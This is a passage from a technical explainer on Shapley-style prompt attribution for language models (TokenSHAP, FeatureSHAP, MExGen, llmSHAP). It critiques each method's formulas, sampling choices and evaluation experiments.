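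The printed algorithm also leaves out the empty prompt, so it counts $2^n - 1$ coalitions. The game from the first section shows the effect of each variation. It has a question, a passage and an instruction, and the score is 12 with all three, 6 with just the question and the passage, and 0 otherwise.

| Rule | Question | Passage | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Difference of means, all eight coalitions | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
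| Difference of means, without the empty prompt | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Difference of means, single deletions only | 3 | 3 | −6 |

Without the empty prompt, the instruction's credit falls from 1.5 to 1, because the same total of 6 is averaged over three coalitions instead of four. This matters only for short prompts, since with ten players the average would run over 511 coalitions instead of 512.

The last row is the important one. The instruction never lowers the score of any coalition, and yet it gets −6. To see why, let $w_i$ be the value when only player $i$ is missing and let $\bar{w}$ be the average of these $n$ values. Player $i$ is present in the other $n-1$ prompts, so its score is

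$$\frac{n\bar{w} - w_i}{n-1} - w_i = \frac{n}{n-1}\,(\bar{w} - w_i) = \frac{n}{n-1}\,(L_i - \bar{L})$$

where $L_i$ is the player's leave-one-out effect and $\bar{L}$ is the average leave-one-out effect. The scores keep the leave-one-out ranking, but they are centred on zero and slightly stretched. In the example, the leave-one-out effects are 12, 12 and 6, with an average of 10. Their distances from the average are 2, 2 and −4, and multiplying by 3/2 gives 3, 3 and −6. A negative score means that deleting the player does less damage than the average deletion. It doesn't mean that the player pushed the model away from its answer.

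The scores also share leave-one-out's weakness with duplicates. In Shapley's market with one left glove and two right gloves, single deletions give the left glove a score of 1 and each right glove −0.5. Similarly, if a prompt states a fact twice and the answer requires it, both copies would get negative scores.

Normalisation can then hide the minus signs. Horovicz and Goldshmidt don't give a formula for it, but scores that sum to zero can't be rescaled to sum to 1 by division alone, so they must be shifted first. For example, subtracting the lowest score and dividing by the new total turns 3, 3 and −6 into 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The instruction now looks irrelevant, although deleting it would halve the score of the full prompt. Making the scores sum to 1 doesn't satisfy efficiency either, because that total is unrelated to the difference in value between the full prompt and the empty one.

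### How many coalitions enter the average

Whether a TokenSHAP score is closer to a Banzhaf value or to a recentred leave-one-out effect depends on the number of random coalitions. The printed algorithm sets the total number of coalitions to

$$\min\left(n, \lfloor (2^n - 1)\, r \rfloor\right)$$

where $r$ is the sampling ratio, and then draws that total minus $n$ at random. The minimum can never exceed $n$, so there is never anything left to draw. Read literally, the algorithm uses single deletions at every ratio. This line stands both in the July 2024 version and in the one published in the proceedings of an Association for Computational Linguistics workshop that November.

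The released code shows that the line is a slip. It calculates $\lfloor (2^n - 1)\, r \rfloor$ and, if the result is larger than $n$, adds random coalitions to the single deletions until it reaches that number. In effect, it takes the maximum where the text has the minimum. (The code also caps the sample size at a separate limit, which is 1,000 coalitions by default.) AgentSHAP's algorithm likewise adds $\lfloor r(2^n - n - 1) \rfloor$ random coalitions to the $n$ single removals. Horovicz and Goldshmidt also found in their test that accuracy varied with the ratio, which could not have happened if the test had followed the printed line.

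With ten tokens and a ratio of 0.1, the code uses 102 coalitions, 10 of them single deletions. The code's default ratio is zero, which produces only single deletions. At higher ratios, longer prompts soon reach the default limit of 1,000 coalitions. Twenty tokens at a ratio of 0.1 would call for more than 100,000 coalitions, but the limit reduces them to 1,000, of which 20 are single deletions.

### The tests of TokenSHAP

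Horovicz and Goldshmidt ran two experiments. In the first, they took prompts from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions for language models, and inserted random words at random places. A good method should give the inserted words less importance than the original ones. They compared TokenSHAP's scores with random scores and with scores from the language model Llama 3, which they prompted to rate each token's importance.

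| Method | Mean importance of original words minus inserted words |
|---|---|
| TokenSHAP | 0.033 |
| Prompted model | 0.019 |
| Random scores | 0.017 |

TokenSHAP shows the largest difference, but random scores show one about half as large (0.017). Random scores can't distinguish inserted words from original ones, so their difference must come from chance or from the way the experiment pools its prompts. Horovicz and Goldshmidt report neither the number of prompts nor a confidence interval, so a reader can't tell whether the gap between TokenSHAP and random scores is larger than noise. They also didn't check that the inserted words were harmless. A stray word can change what a model writes, and then a faithful method should give it credit. The experiment also doesn't compare TokenSHAP with plain leave-one-out effects, which require the same number of answers as TokenSHAP at its default setting.

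The second experiment varied the sampling ratio from 0 to 1 and measured the cosine similarity between the estimated scores and "true Shapley values". Horovicz and Goldshmidt found that accuracy stayed fairly stable at ratios of 0 and 0.1 if the sample always included the single deletions. A ratio of 0.2 added a few random coalitions, which could introduce noise without much benefit. Ratios of 0.4 and above gave better estimates than lower ratios.

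The meaning of this result depends on how the researchers computed the true values, and they say only that they did so "comprehensively". If they applied Shapley's weighted formula to all coalitions, the experiment tested an approximation of Shapley values. If they applied the difference of means instead, the only formula they give for calculating a score, it tested how quickly an estimate of Banzhaf values approaches the true ones. The second possibility seems at least as likely as the first.

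Normalisation can also inflate cosine similarity. In the three-part game, the Shapley values 5, 5 and 2 and the single-deletion scores 3, 3 and −6 have a cosine similarity of 0.33. Subtracting the lowest number from each set gives 3, 3, 0 and 9, 9, 0, which have a cosine similarity of 1.

*Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (Goldshmidt, 2025) extends the method to objects in images. It cites TokenSHAP for the stronger claim that single removals alone reach a 92% correlation with exact Shapley values. The text of TokenSHAP does not include this figure, and its experiment measured cosine similarity, not correlation.

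AgentSHAP's faithfulness test has a different weakness. Horovicz gives Shapley's weighted formula in that paper, so the Banzhaf objection doesn't apply to the stated target. In the test, removing the highest-scoring tool reduced similarity by an average of 0.67, compared with 0.05 for the lowest-scoring tool. But the test is partly circular, because the scores are computed partly from these same single removals, and a tool whose removal changes the answer a great deal will tend to score high for that reason.

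### FeatureSHAP: larger players for code

Scores for single tokens are hard to interpret when a prompt contains several requirements for a program. In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built FeatureSHAP on TokenSHAP, using larger players that they call features. They applied it to writing code from a description and summarising existing code.

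For code generation, GPT-4.1-mini divides the description into pieces, such as the main task, a constraint or the required output. The model must copy the text exactly, and a check confirms that the pieces join to form the original. For summarisation, a parser divides the code into the function's declaration and its top-level statements. FeatureSHAP then deletes these features and regenerates the output, as TokenSHAP does.

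The choice of players now depends partly on another model. Vitale and colleagues ran the splitter ten times on each description. The most common split appeared in 86% of runs on average, and all ten splits were the same for at least half of the descriptions. For the least consistent description, the most common split appeared only twice. Since grouping affects the credits, an unstable split makes them unstable too.

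FeatureSHAP also replaces TF-IDF with measures suited to each task. For code it uses CodeBLEU, which combines comparisons of word sequences, syntax trees and the flow of data between variables. For summaries it uses BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts using embeddings that take context into account. Vitale and colleagues rejected scoring code by whether it passes its tests, because an original and a regenerated program that both fail would get the same score, however different they are.

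To test FeatureSHAP, Vitale and colleagues inserted a nonsense sentence into each prompt, such as one about zebras that navigate caves by sonar. Unlike Horovicz and Goldshmidt, they kept only the cases in which adding the sentence to the complete prompt left the model's output exactly the same. They ran the test on GPT-4.1-nano and three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder, with greedy decoding. The table shows the average share of credit that went to the inserted sentence, as a range across the four models.

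| Method | Code generation | Code summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| FeatureSHAP | 0.010–0.029 | 0.017–0.049 |
| TokenSHAP, summed over the sentence | 0.044–0.102 | 0.041–0.097 |
| Random scores | 0.161–0.180 | 0.173–0.194 |

The median for FeatureSHAP was zero in every case. These figures are much clearer than those in TokenSHAP's own experiment, but the design may guarantee most of the result. Vitale and colleagues set the sampling ratio to zero, which means that only single deletions are tested. Deleting the inserted sentence restores the original prompt, and the filter already ensures that the original prompt gives the same output. The similarity is therefore 1, the highest possible, so the sentence automatically gets the lowest score or ties for it. TokenSHAP lacks this advantage because it deletes one word of the nonsense sentence at a time, which creates prompts that the filter never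 checked, and then adds up the words' scores.

Elsewhere the article refers to exact scores over all coalitions and says it excluded prompts with more than 12 features because of the computation these scores require. If the scores were computed this way, the result would be informative, because a sentence that has no effect in the full prompt could still matter in a shorter one. But the measurements of computation are consistent with deleting one feature at a time. FeatureSHAP used about seven coalitions per code generation prompt, whereas seven features have 127 non-empty coalitions.

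The filter also selects prompts whose outputs are hard to change. For GPT-4.1-nano on code generation, 127 cases remained from a benchmark of 1,140 tasks. Only 54 remained in a harder version of the test, where Vitale and colleagues inserted a feature from another prompt in the same benchmark. They also asked GPT-5-mini to read each prompt and output and assign the credits directly. It gave the inserted feature a lower average share than FeatureSHAP did in three of the eight combinations of model and task, but none of those three differences was statistically significant. GPT-5-mini assigned credits without testing how the other model behaves, so it could do well by spotting text that looked out of place. A low score for inserted text is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness.

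FeatureSHAP's savings in time and money are easier to establish. TokenSHAP needed about 142 shortened prompts for each code generation task, roughly one per token. With GPT-4.1-nano, TokenSHAP took about 51 seconds per explanation and FeatureSHAP about 15, and the price fell from about $0.015 to $0.002. For summarisation, the price fell from about $0.005 to less than $0.0002. Nearly all of the savings come from having fewer players, so grouping tokens would also make plain leave-one-out cheaper.

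Vitale and colleagues suggest that developers could use the scores to shorten their prompts by removing features with little influence. Unnormalised leave-one-out effects are better for deciding what to remove, because after a shift a feature can score zero merely by being the least important in the prompt, like the instruction in the three-part game.

Thirty-seven people from the researchers' academic network saw the input, the output and the highlighted features for six explanations, three for each task, and rated them. Only seven worked in industry, and 18 were doctoral students. The median rating across both tasks was 4 out of 5 for faithfulness and for usefulness, though the median for faithfulness was 3 for one code generation example.

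Participants judged whether the highlights matched the parts they considered important, without seeing what the model wrote when those parts were missing, so their ratings don't measure faithfulness to the model. If a model ignores a key requirement, faithful highlights should look wrong to a developer, and a misleading method could still match the developer's expectations. The survey also had no comparison group that worked without highlights or with highlights from another method, so it can't show that FeatureSHAP improved anyone's decisions. One participant worried about the opposite effect, that developers might accept code that handled the highlighted requirements well and overlook the rest.

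## MExGen: scoring summaries and long answers

FeatureSHAP saves model calls by grouping tokens before scoring. MExGen also starts with large groups, but then splits the ones that turn out to matter. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents MExGen, which is designed for summaries and for answers to questions about a supplied text, where the prompt may be a whole news article. The user chooses how to turn the model's output into a number and how to turn those numbers into credits. One way of computing the credits approximates Shapley values.

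### Six scalarizers

Monteiro Paes and colleagues use "scalarizer" to mean a function that turns a model's output into a number, so the scalarizer supplies the value function. In the table, $y$ is the original answer, which has $T$ tokens; $x_S$ is the prompt with only the players in $S$ present; and $y'$ is the model's new answer to that prompt.

| Scalarizer | Required from the model | Value of coalition $S$ |
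|---|---|---|
| Log Prob | log-probabilities | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x_S, y_{<t})$ |
| Sim | text | cosine similarity between the embeddings of $y$ and $y'$ |
| BERT | text | BERTScore of $y$ and $y'$ |
| BART | text | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log q(y_t \mid y', y_{<t})$, where $q$ is a second model |
| SUMM | text | nearly the same as BART, with a summarisation model as $q$ |
| Log NLI | text | log-odds that $y$ and $y'$ imply each other |

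Log Prob is a fixed-answer score equal to Captum's default score divided by the length of the answer. According to IBM's *API reference*, the released software can also use the product of the token probabilities, which can change each part's share of the credit.

The other five scalarizers use regeneration. Sim compares one embedding per text, while BERTScore compares the texts token by token. For each token of the original answer, BERTScore finds the most similar token in the new one, and the average of these similarities is the recall $R$. Matching each token of the new answer to the original in the same way gives the precision $P$, and the score is $2PR/(P+R)$.

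BART and SUMM both use a second model, which takes the new answer as input and scores the original one. SUMM imitates what the SHAP library does when a model returns only text. Monteiro Paes and colleagues had to work out this behavior from the library's code.

Log NLI uses a natural language inference model, which estimates the probability that one text follows from another. Suppose the original summary is "Profits rose, helped by strong sales" and the new one is "Profits rose." The second follows from the first with a probability of 0.9, but the first follows from the second with a probability of only 0.4. The geometric mean of the two is 0.6, and the score is its log-odds, 0.41. This score should also reflect a missing "not", which hardly affects the TF-IDF similarity in TokenSHAP.

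### From sentences to words

IBM's *MExGen for Question Answering* uses a passage about Beyoncé's film career as its example. The question is "What movie did Beyonce star in in 2003?", but the passage omits the film's title, and the model Flan-T5-Large answers "musical comedy". MExGen explains this answer in four steps.

1. Divide the passage into its six sentences. The question always stays in the prompt and can't receive credit.
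2. Delete sentences in various combinations, score the stored answer with Log Prob each time, and calculate a credit for each sentence.
3. Split the most important sentence into words.
4. Repeat the scoring with 30 players, which are the 25 words of that sentence and the five sentences that remain whole.

In the first round, the sentence about the 2003 film gets 5.44 and no other sentence gets more than 0.05. A credit of 5.44 means deleting the sentence divides the probability of each answer token by about 230 on average. In the second round, "comedy" gets 3.00, "musical" 2.66, "2003" 1.78 and "as" 1.74, while "Lilly", the name of Beyoncé's character, gets −0.63.

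The 25 word credits from the second round add up to 9.41, well above the sentence's credit of 5.44, so they aren't shares of that credit. Readers can still use them to compare words with each other.

For news articles, MExGen uses a grammatical parse to split sentences into phrases of up to about ten words. An automatic rule decides which units to split. It rescales the credits to run from −1 to 1, then splits a unit only if its credit is among the $k$ highest and reaches a threshold. In the experiments, $k$ was one for question answering, three for summaries by a small model, and a quarter of the number of sentences for summaries by larger models.

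The saving depends on the first round finding the right sentences. If a sentence wrongly gets a low credit, MExGen never looks inside it.

### L-SHAP: Shapley values among neighbours

L-SHAP, the Shapley-like option, deletes a unit together with a few of its neighbours and keeps everything else. Let $B_i$ be the neighbours of player $i$, $R$ the set of neighbours removed, and $K$ the most that can be removed at once. The credit is

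$$\xi_i = \frac{1}{K+1} \sum_{R \subseteq B_i,\ |R| \le K} \binom{|B_i|}{|R|}^{-1} \left[ v(N \setminus R) - v(N \setminus (R \cup \{i\})) \right]$$

The formula averages the marginal contributions for each number of missing neighbours from zero to $K$, and then averages those averages. It would give the exact Shapley value if every other player counted as a neighbour and $K$ were $n-1$.

IBM's *MExGen for Summarization* applies L-SHAP to a 17-sentence article about the clothing company Inditex, with two neighbours on each side of a sentence and $K = 2$, so at most three sentences are missing at a time, and they are always close together.

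| Sentences missing | Versions of the article |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| One | 17 |
| Two, at most four places apart | 58 |
| Three, with gaps of at most two places | 56 |
| Total | 132 |

With these settings, $d$ units require $9d - 21$ versions for $d \ge 4$. IBM then splits two sentences into 16 phrases, which makes 31 units and 258 versions. The two rounds together take 390 model calls. If all 17 sentences split into phrases at the same rate, a single round over every phrase would take about 1,200 calls. Exact Shapley values for the 17 sentences alone would require 131,072 coalitions.

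However, L-SHAP uses only nearly complete prompts. With 17 players, the Shapley value gives the leave-one-out effect a weight of 1/17, while L-SHAP gives it 1/3. L-SHAP credits satisfy neither efficiency nor symmetry. In the earlier game with a question, a passage and an instruction, the Shapley values are 5, 5 and 2. With one neighbour on each side and $K = 1$, L-SHAP gives 6, 7.5 and 3. The question and the passage contribute equally to every coalition, but the passage gets more because it is in the middle and has two neighbours.

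Distance also matters when a document repeats a fact. If the fact appears in the first and tenth sentences, L-SHAP never deletes both copies at once, so both can get zero credit. This can happen in news articles, which often state the main fact in the opening and return to it later.

### C-LIME: fitting a line

C-LIME is not a Shapley method. It adapts LIME, a method from 2016 that approximates a model's behaviour near one input with a linear formula. Let $z_{ji}$ be 1 if player $i$ is present in the $j$-th altered prompt $S_j$ and 0 if it is absent. C-LIME chooses the numbers $w$ that minimise

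$$\sum_j \pi_j \left( w_0 + \sum_i w_i z_{ji} - v(S_j) \right)^2$$

and $w_i$ is the credit of player $i$. The weights $\pi_j$ give the same total weight to each number of deletions. Lundberg and Lee showed that a regression of this kind can return Shapley values, but only with a particular set of weights, which C-LIME doesn't use.

Standard LIME uses thousands of altered prompts and may delete any number of units at once. C-LIME uses five or ten prompts per unit and deletes at most two or three units at a time. Unlike L-SHAP, it can delete distant units together, so it has some chance of detecting a repeated fact.

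IBM's *MExGen Quick Start* applies C-LIME to an eight-sentence news story about a skull found beside the M54 near Telford. The model's summary mentions a skull on a motorway in Shropshire and further skeletal remains. The sentence about the remains scores 0.63, the sentence about the skull and the M54 scores 0.51, and no other sentence scores more than 0.03. The story never mentions Shropshire. Because these scores are for the summary as a whole, they can't show which sentence led the model to add that word, which would require scoring the sentences for "Shropshire" separately.

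### Deleting the top-ranked text

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested whether the text with the highest credits affects the model most. They ranked the units by credit per token, deleted them in that order, and recorded how far the score fell. Plotting the fall against the share of tokens deleted gives a perturbation curve. The area under this curve, measured up to 20% of tokens deleted, is larger when a method finds influential text sooner.

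The summarisation datasets were XSUM, which pairs news articles with one-sentence summaries, and CNN/Daily Mail. The question-answering dataset was SQuAD, whose questions are about paragraphs from Wikipedia. The models ranged from DistilBART, with 306 million parameters, to Flan-UL2, with 20 billion. Each combination of dataset and model used 500 or 1,000 examples. The main competitor was PartitionSHAP, the SHAP library's partition explainer, with its credits summed over the output tokens. It received at least as many model calls as MExGen.

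| Dataset | Model | PartitionSHAP | Leave-one-out | L-SHAP | C-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | DistilBART | 9.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 13.6 |
| XSUM | Flan-UL2 | 13.7 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 17.2 |
| XSUM | Llama-3-8B | 20.2 | 22.1 | 22.2 | 22.4 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | DistilBART | 9.7 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Flan-UL2 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Llama-3-8B | 22.1 | 26.1 | 26.3 | 26.4 |
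| SQuAD | Flan-T5-Large | 58.8 | 60.2 | 61.1 | 62.7 |
| SQuAD | Llama-3-8B | 38.5 | 54.9 | 57.0 | 56.4 |

MExGen beat PartitionSHAP in seven of the eight rows, but so did plain leave-one-out within the same framework. L-SHAP gained at most 2.1 points over leave-one-out and lost by 0.1 in one row. Most of MExGen's advantage therefore seems to come from its choice of units and from staying close to the full prompt, and little of it from averaging over coalitions. (For Flan-UL2 and Llama-3, all three variants used leave-one-out in the first round, so they split the same sentences.)

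The test deletes only a fifth of the text, so it also favours methods that stay close to the full prompt. PartitionSHAP deletes larger portions, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest may be why its curve sometimes catches up later. PartitionSHAP also estimates a different quantity, and a low score here doesn't show that it estimates that quantity badly.

The comparison between C-LIME and Captum's version of LIME is cleaner because both used the same units, score and number of model calls. C-LIME was clearly better, though Monteiro Paes and colleagues could run this comparison only for DistilBART on XSUM.

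### Which scalarizers agree

To see how much the scalarizer matters, Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated credits under all six and compared the rankings of the units. The table gives the average rank correlation between each text-only scalarizer and Log Prob for credits calculated with L-SHAP.

| Scalarizer | DistilBART on XSUM | Flan-T5-Large on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Sim | 0.57 | 0.46 |
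| Log NLI | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| SUMM | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| BART | 0.40 | 0.46 |

The text-only scalarizers agree much better with one another. Their correlations range from 0.63 to 0.93 on XSUM and from 0.77 to 0.89 on SQuAD. SUMM and BART agree most closely on each dataset, which is expected because the researchers used the same DistilBART model for both. BERT and Sim come next on XSUM, at 0.90, and reach 0.88 on SQuAD.

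The choice between fixed-answer scoring and regeneration changed the rankings more than the choice of similarity measure did. A likely reason is that a deletion can make the original answer less probable without changing what the model writes. Log Prob reflects that drop in probability, which text-only scores do not capture.

Part of the disagreement is about units that hardly matter. Cosine similarity gives more weight to large credits, and by that measure the text-only scores are much closer to Log Prob on SQuAD, with similarities of 0.77 to 0.81. On XSUM the similarity is only 0.53 to 0.68, so the methods also disagree about important units there.

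The scores disagree on the Inditex article, for example. With BERT, SUMM and BART, the opening sentence about earnings ranks first. With Sim, the top passage is about the founder of Zara and the firm's online stores, and with Log NLI, it is an analyst's remark that the firm may not need to open as many shops. When IBM splits the passage about Zara, the phrase "How Zara's founder became" gets far more credit than the phrase about online stores under all five scores. The passage seems to matter mostly because it names Zara, which the summary also does.

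In that example, the model's first-round summary reports a rise in profits helped by a surge in sales, but its second-round summary of the same article leaves out the sales. The sentence credits and the phrase credits therefore apply to different texts. Anyone using regeneration over several rounds should check that the original answer has stayed the same.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend Log Prob where it is available, because its rankings did well even when BERTScore or SUMM measured the effect of the deletions. BERT was the best substitute for it on XSUM.

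### Asking the model instead

Asking the model which parts of the article it used takes less compute. Monteiro Paes and colleagues numbered the article's sentences and phrases, showed the model its own summary, and asked it to list the most important ones in order. They then ran the same deletion test on these lists.

| Dataset | Model | Scalarizer | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | Model's own list |
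|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | Granite-3.3-8B | Log Prob | 18.9 | 19.0 | 18.9 | 9.5 |
| XSUM | Granite-3.3-8B | BART | 15.4 | 14.4 | 14.2 | 12.4 |
| XSUM | DeepSeek-V3 | BART | 12.7 | 12.3 | 12.3 | 10.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Granite-3.3-8B | Log Prob | 17.3 | 17.4 | 16.9 | 7.1 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Granite-3.3-8B | BART | 11.9 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 8.9 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | DeepSeek-V3 | BART | 14.1 | 14.0 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

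Granite's lists did about half as well as MExGen under Log Prob, or worse. The gap was smaller under BART, and on CNN/Daily Mail the much larger DeepSeek-V3 matched leave-one-out. MExGen had an advantage because it had already measured the effects of many deletions with the same scalarizer, while the model had to predict them. DeepSeek-V3 is now an old model, and the results don't show how well current models would do.

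### What people could tell apart

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also surveyed 88 machine learning practitioners at a large technology company. Participants read an XSUM article and DistilBART's summary of it. They then saw pairs of highlighted versions of the article and chose the version in each pair that better explained how the model produced the summary.

The answers differed from the deletion tests in three ways.

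- C-LIME and L-SHAP had almost the same area under the curve for this model and dataset, 13.6 and 13.8. People nevertheless judged C-LIME the more faithful ($p = 0.011$) and also preferred it ($p = 0.007$).
- PartitionSHAP had scored only 9.4, but people's judgements of it and C-LIME didn't differ significantly ($p = 0.57$).
- BERT beat Log Prob by 57% to 35% on perceived faithfulness, although Log Prob had done better in the deletion tests.

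Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that in some cases a user may lose nothing by having only text. The survey is weak evidence for this because, like the FeatureSHAP survey, it measured only how plausible the highlights looked. BERT may have won because it highlights text that resembles the summary, whether or not the model depended on that text.

About 56% of participants preferred the version that mixed phrases with whole sentences to the one that used only whole sentences, which wasn't a significant majority. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that lets users customise the attributions. Participants in that study found its explanations more useful than those of MExGen or PartitionSHAP.

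### When a commercial model hides its probabilities

Many commercial models don't provide the log-probabilities that Log Prob needs. Microsoft, for example, lists them as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate text before answering. The forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message with the same restriction for the GPT-5 series. According to a reply in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, even the GPT-5 chat variant, which doesn't reason, returned no log-probabilities.

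There has been at least one exception. In January 2026, a developer reported in the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* that both models returned log-probabilities with reasoning switched off, unless the output had to follow a fixed data format. OpenAI has scheduled GPT-5.1 to shut down on 1 April 2027.

Claude doesn't return log-probabilities either, as Molnar noted. In 2025, a reply to Jiri_Podivin in the forum thread *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* confirmed that they were unavailable for Gemini through Google's OpenAI-compatible interface. That leaves open whether Google's native interface provides them. All these reports predate GPT-6 and Gemini 4. Access varies with the model, interface and settings, so it is worth testing before planning an analysis.

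Commercial interfaces that return log-probabilities typically give them only for the tokens the model has just written and a few top alternatives. Log Prob needs them for a stored answer, which may become very improbable when part of the prompt is removed. The answer's tokens may then not be among those returned. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore assume access to log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary. For Granite, they instead used a server setting that returns the log-probabilities of text the user supplies.

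The problem doesn't arise with models whose weights can be downloaded. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), for example, ran L-SHAP with probability scoring on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. *ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025) describes the toolkit that contains MExGen, which works with either kind of access.

A user who gets only text can still measure how the answer changes. The scoring models are small enough to run locally (the largest in these experiments has 1.5 billion parameters), so regenerating the answers accounts for most of the cost. If the answer is a single label, such as "approve" or "reject", the user can also run each altered prompt many times and record the share of runs that return the original label. With 50 runs per prompt, the standard error of that share is at most 7 percentage points, but the 132 versions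 of the Inditex article would take 6,600 calls. Counting doesn't work for a long summary, because the exact wording rarely comes back. An open model could score the stored summary instead, but the credits would then describe the open model rather than the one that wrote the summary.

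## llmSHAP: when the model's answers are random

TokenSHAP, FeatureSHAP and five of MExGen's six scalarizers rely on regeneration, so with random decoding the same coalition can get a different score each time. Shapley's axioms assume that each coalition has one value. Naudot and colleagues examined what happens to the axioms when this assumption fails in *llmSHAP* (November 2025), which is also the name of their software library. They compare four ways of calculating credits.

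- Fresh draws: apply Shapley's formula and have the model write a new answer every time a coalition appears in it.
- Cached draws: have the model answer each coalition once, and reuse that answer wherever the coalition appears.
- Sliding window: calculate Shapley values for a few neighbouring players while all the others stay in the prompt, move the window along by one player, and average each player's credits over the windows that contain it.
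- Leave-one-out: remove each player from the full prompt in turn.

| Variant | Model calls for ten players | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh draws | 10,240 | only on average |
| Cached draws | 1,024 | exact for the stored answers |
| Sliding window of three | 64 | can fail even without randomness |
| Leave-one-out | 11 | can fail even without randomness |

Each of the ten players has 512 marginal contributions, and each contribution requires two answers, for a total of 10,240 model calls. These calls cover only 1,024 different coalitions, so caching avoids 90% of the calls.

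According to llmSHAP's *API Reference*, caching is off by default, but the examples in the *Tutorials* turn it on. One example explains the answer to "In what city is the Eiffel Tower?" and keeps "In", "is" and "the" in every prompt. That leaves four words as players and 16 coalitions, compared with 128 if all seven words were players. The three fixed words become the reference, so the credits measure what the other words add to "In is the" rather than to an empty prompt.

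### Why the credits stop adding up

Suppose a prompt has two parts, A and B, and the value of a coalition is the similarity between its answer and the original one. With both parts, the model always repeats the original answer, for a value of 1. With only B, or with neither part, its answer has a similarity of 0. With only A, it repeats the original in half of the runs and otherwise writes something with a similarity of 0. The Shapley values are

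$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}[v(A) - v(\emptyset)] + \tfrac{1}{2}[v(AB) - v(B)]$$

$$\phi_B = \tfrac{1}{2}[v(B) - v(\emptyset)] + \tfrac{1}{2}[v(AB) - v(A)]$$

The value of A alone appears in both lines with opposite signs. If it is the same number both times, it cancels when the credits are added. With fresh draws, the two numbers may differ. The four combinations below are equally likely.

| $v(A)$ in A's credit | $v(A)$ in B's credit | Credit of A | Credit of B | Sum |
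|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The full prompt is worth 1 more than the empty one, but half of the time the credits add up to 1.5 or 0.5.

### What averaging restores

Naudot and colleagues write that sampling the model repeatedly for each coalition makes the credits more stable but doesn't restore efficiency. That is true of a single calculation with fresh draws, but efficiency does hold on average. In the table above, the average credits are 0.75 and 0.25, which add up to 1.

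The same argument works for any number of players. Let $\mu(S)$ be the average score of all the answers the model might give to coalition $S$, and let $\hat\phi_i$ be player $i$'s credit from fresh draws. Shapley's formula only adds and subtracts scores with fixed weights, so each score can be replaced by its average:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \hat\phi_i\Big] = \sum_i \phi_i(\mu) = \mu(N) - \mu(\emptyset)$$

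*Improving KernelSHAP* (2020), which develops faster estimators of Shapley values, uses the same property for games with random payoffs. The Shapley values of the average game equal the average of the random game's Shapley values.

The size of the gap in a single calculation depends on how much the scores vary. Suppose that every score varies independently with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The variance of one player's credit is then

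$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_i) = \frac{2\sigma^2}{n^2} \sum_{s=0}^{n-1} \binom{n-1}{s}^{-1}$$

For ten players, this gives a standard deviation of 0.22σ per credit. With fresh draws, the ten credits are independent, and their sum has a standard deviation of 0.68σ around the expected total. Averaging $m$ answers each time a coalition appears divides both figures by $\sqrt{m}$, so with 100 answers the sum typically differs from the expected total by about 0.07σ. A larger $m$ shrinks this gap further but rarely brings it to zero.

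One can remove it completely by calculating one average for each coalition and using that average everywhere. These averages define an ordinary game with one number per coalition, and its Shapley values satisfy all four axioms. This need not take more calls than fresh draws. Ten answers for each of 1,024 coalitions also take 10,240 calls, and the standard deviation of each credit falls from 0.22σ to 0.07σ. There is little reason to use fresh draws except to follow the formula literally.

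In *Explaining the Uncertain*, Chau, Muandet and Sejdinovic (2023) give a more general variance formula that allows the scores to be correlated. They also warn against treating the variance of each coalition's score as a game and calculating its Shapley values, because this divides the model's variability among the players but doesn't give the uncertainty of their credits. Their axioms for random games assign one random payoff to each coalition, which matches cached draws. However, they also assume that the empty coalition has a fixed value, while a language model's answer to an empty prompt can vary.

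### What caching hides

With cached draws, only the first and last rows of the two-part example can occur. Either A gets all the credit or the two parts share it equally, and both outcomes are equally likely. The credits add up to 1 in both cases, and a user who runs the calculation once sees no sign that another run could give a different result. Naudot and colleagues warn that caching can make the model seem less random than it is in actual use.

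The null player axiom also doesn't guarantee zero credit for a word that has no effect on how likely any answer is. The prompts with and without that word still get separate answers, which differ by chance, so the word isn't a null player in the stored results and receives some credit. In a ten-word prompt, if scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, its credit will typically be about 0.02 above or below zero. The average credit in such a prompt is about 0.1 at most, so a gap of a few hundredths between two words is weak evidence that one matters more.

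The cached credits satisfy efficiency exactly, but their sum is further from the expected total, on average, than the sum of the credits from fresh draws. The cached sum depends on one answer to the full prompt and one to the empty prompt, so under the same assumptions it has a standard deviation of 1.41σ around the expected total. The standard deviation with fresh draws is 0.68σ, because they include ten answers to each of those prompts.

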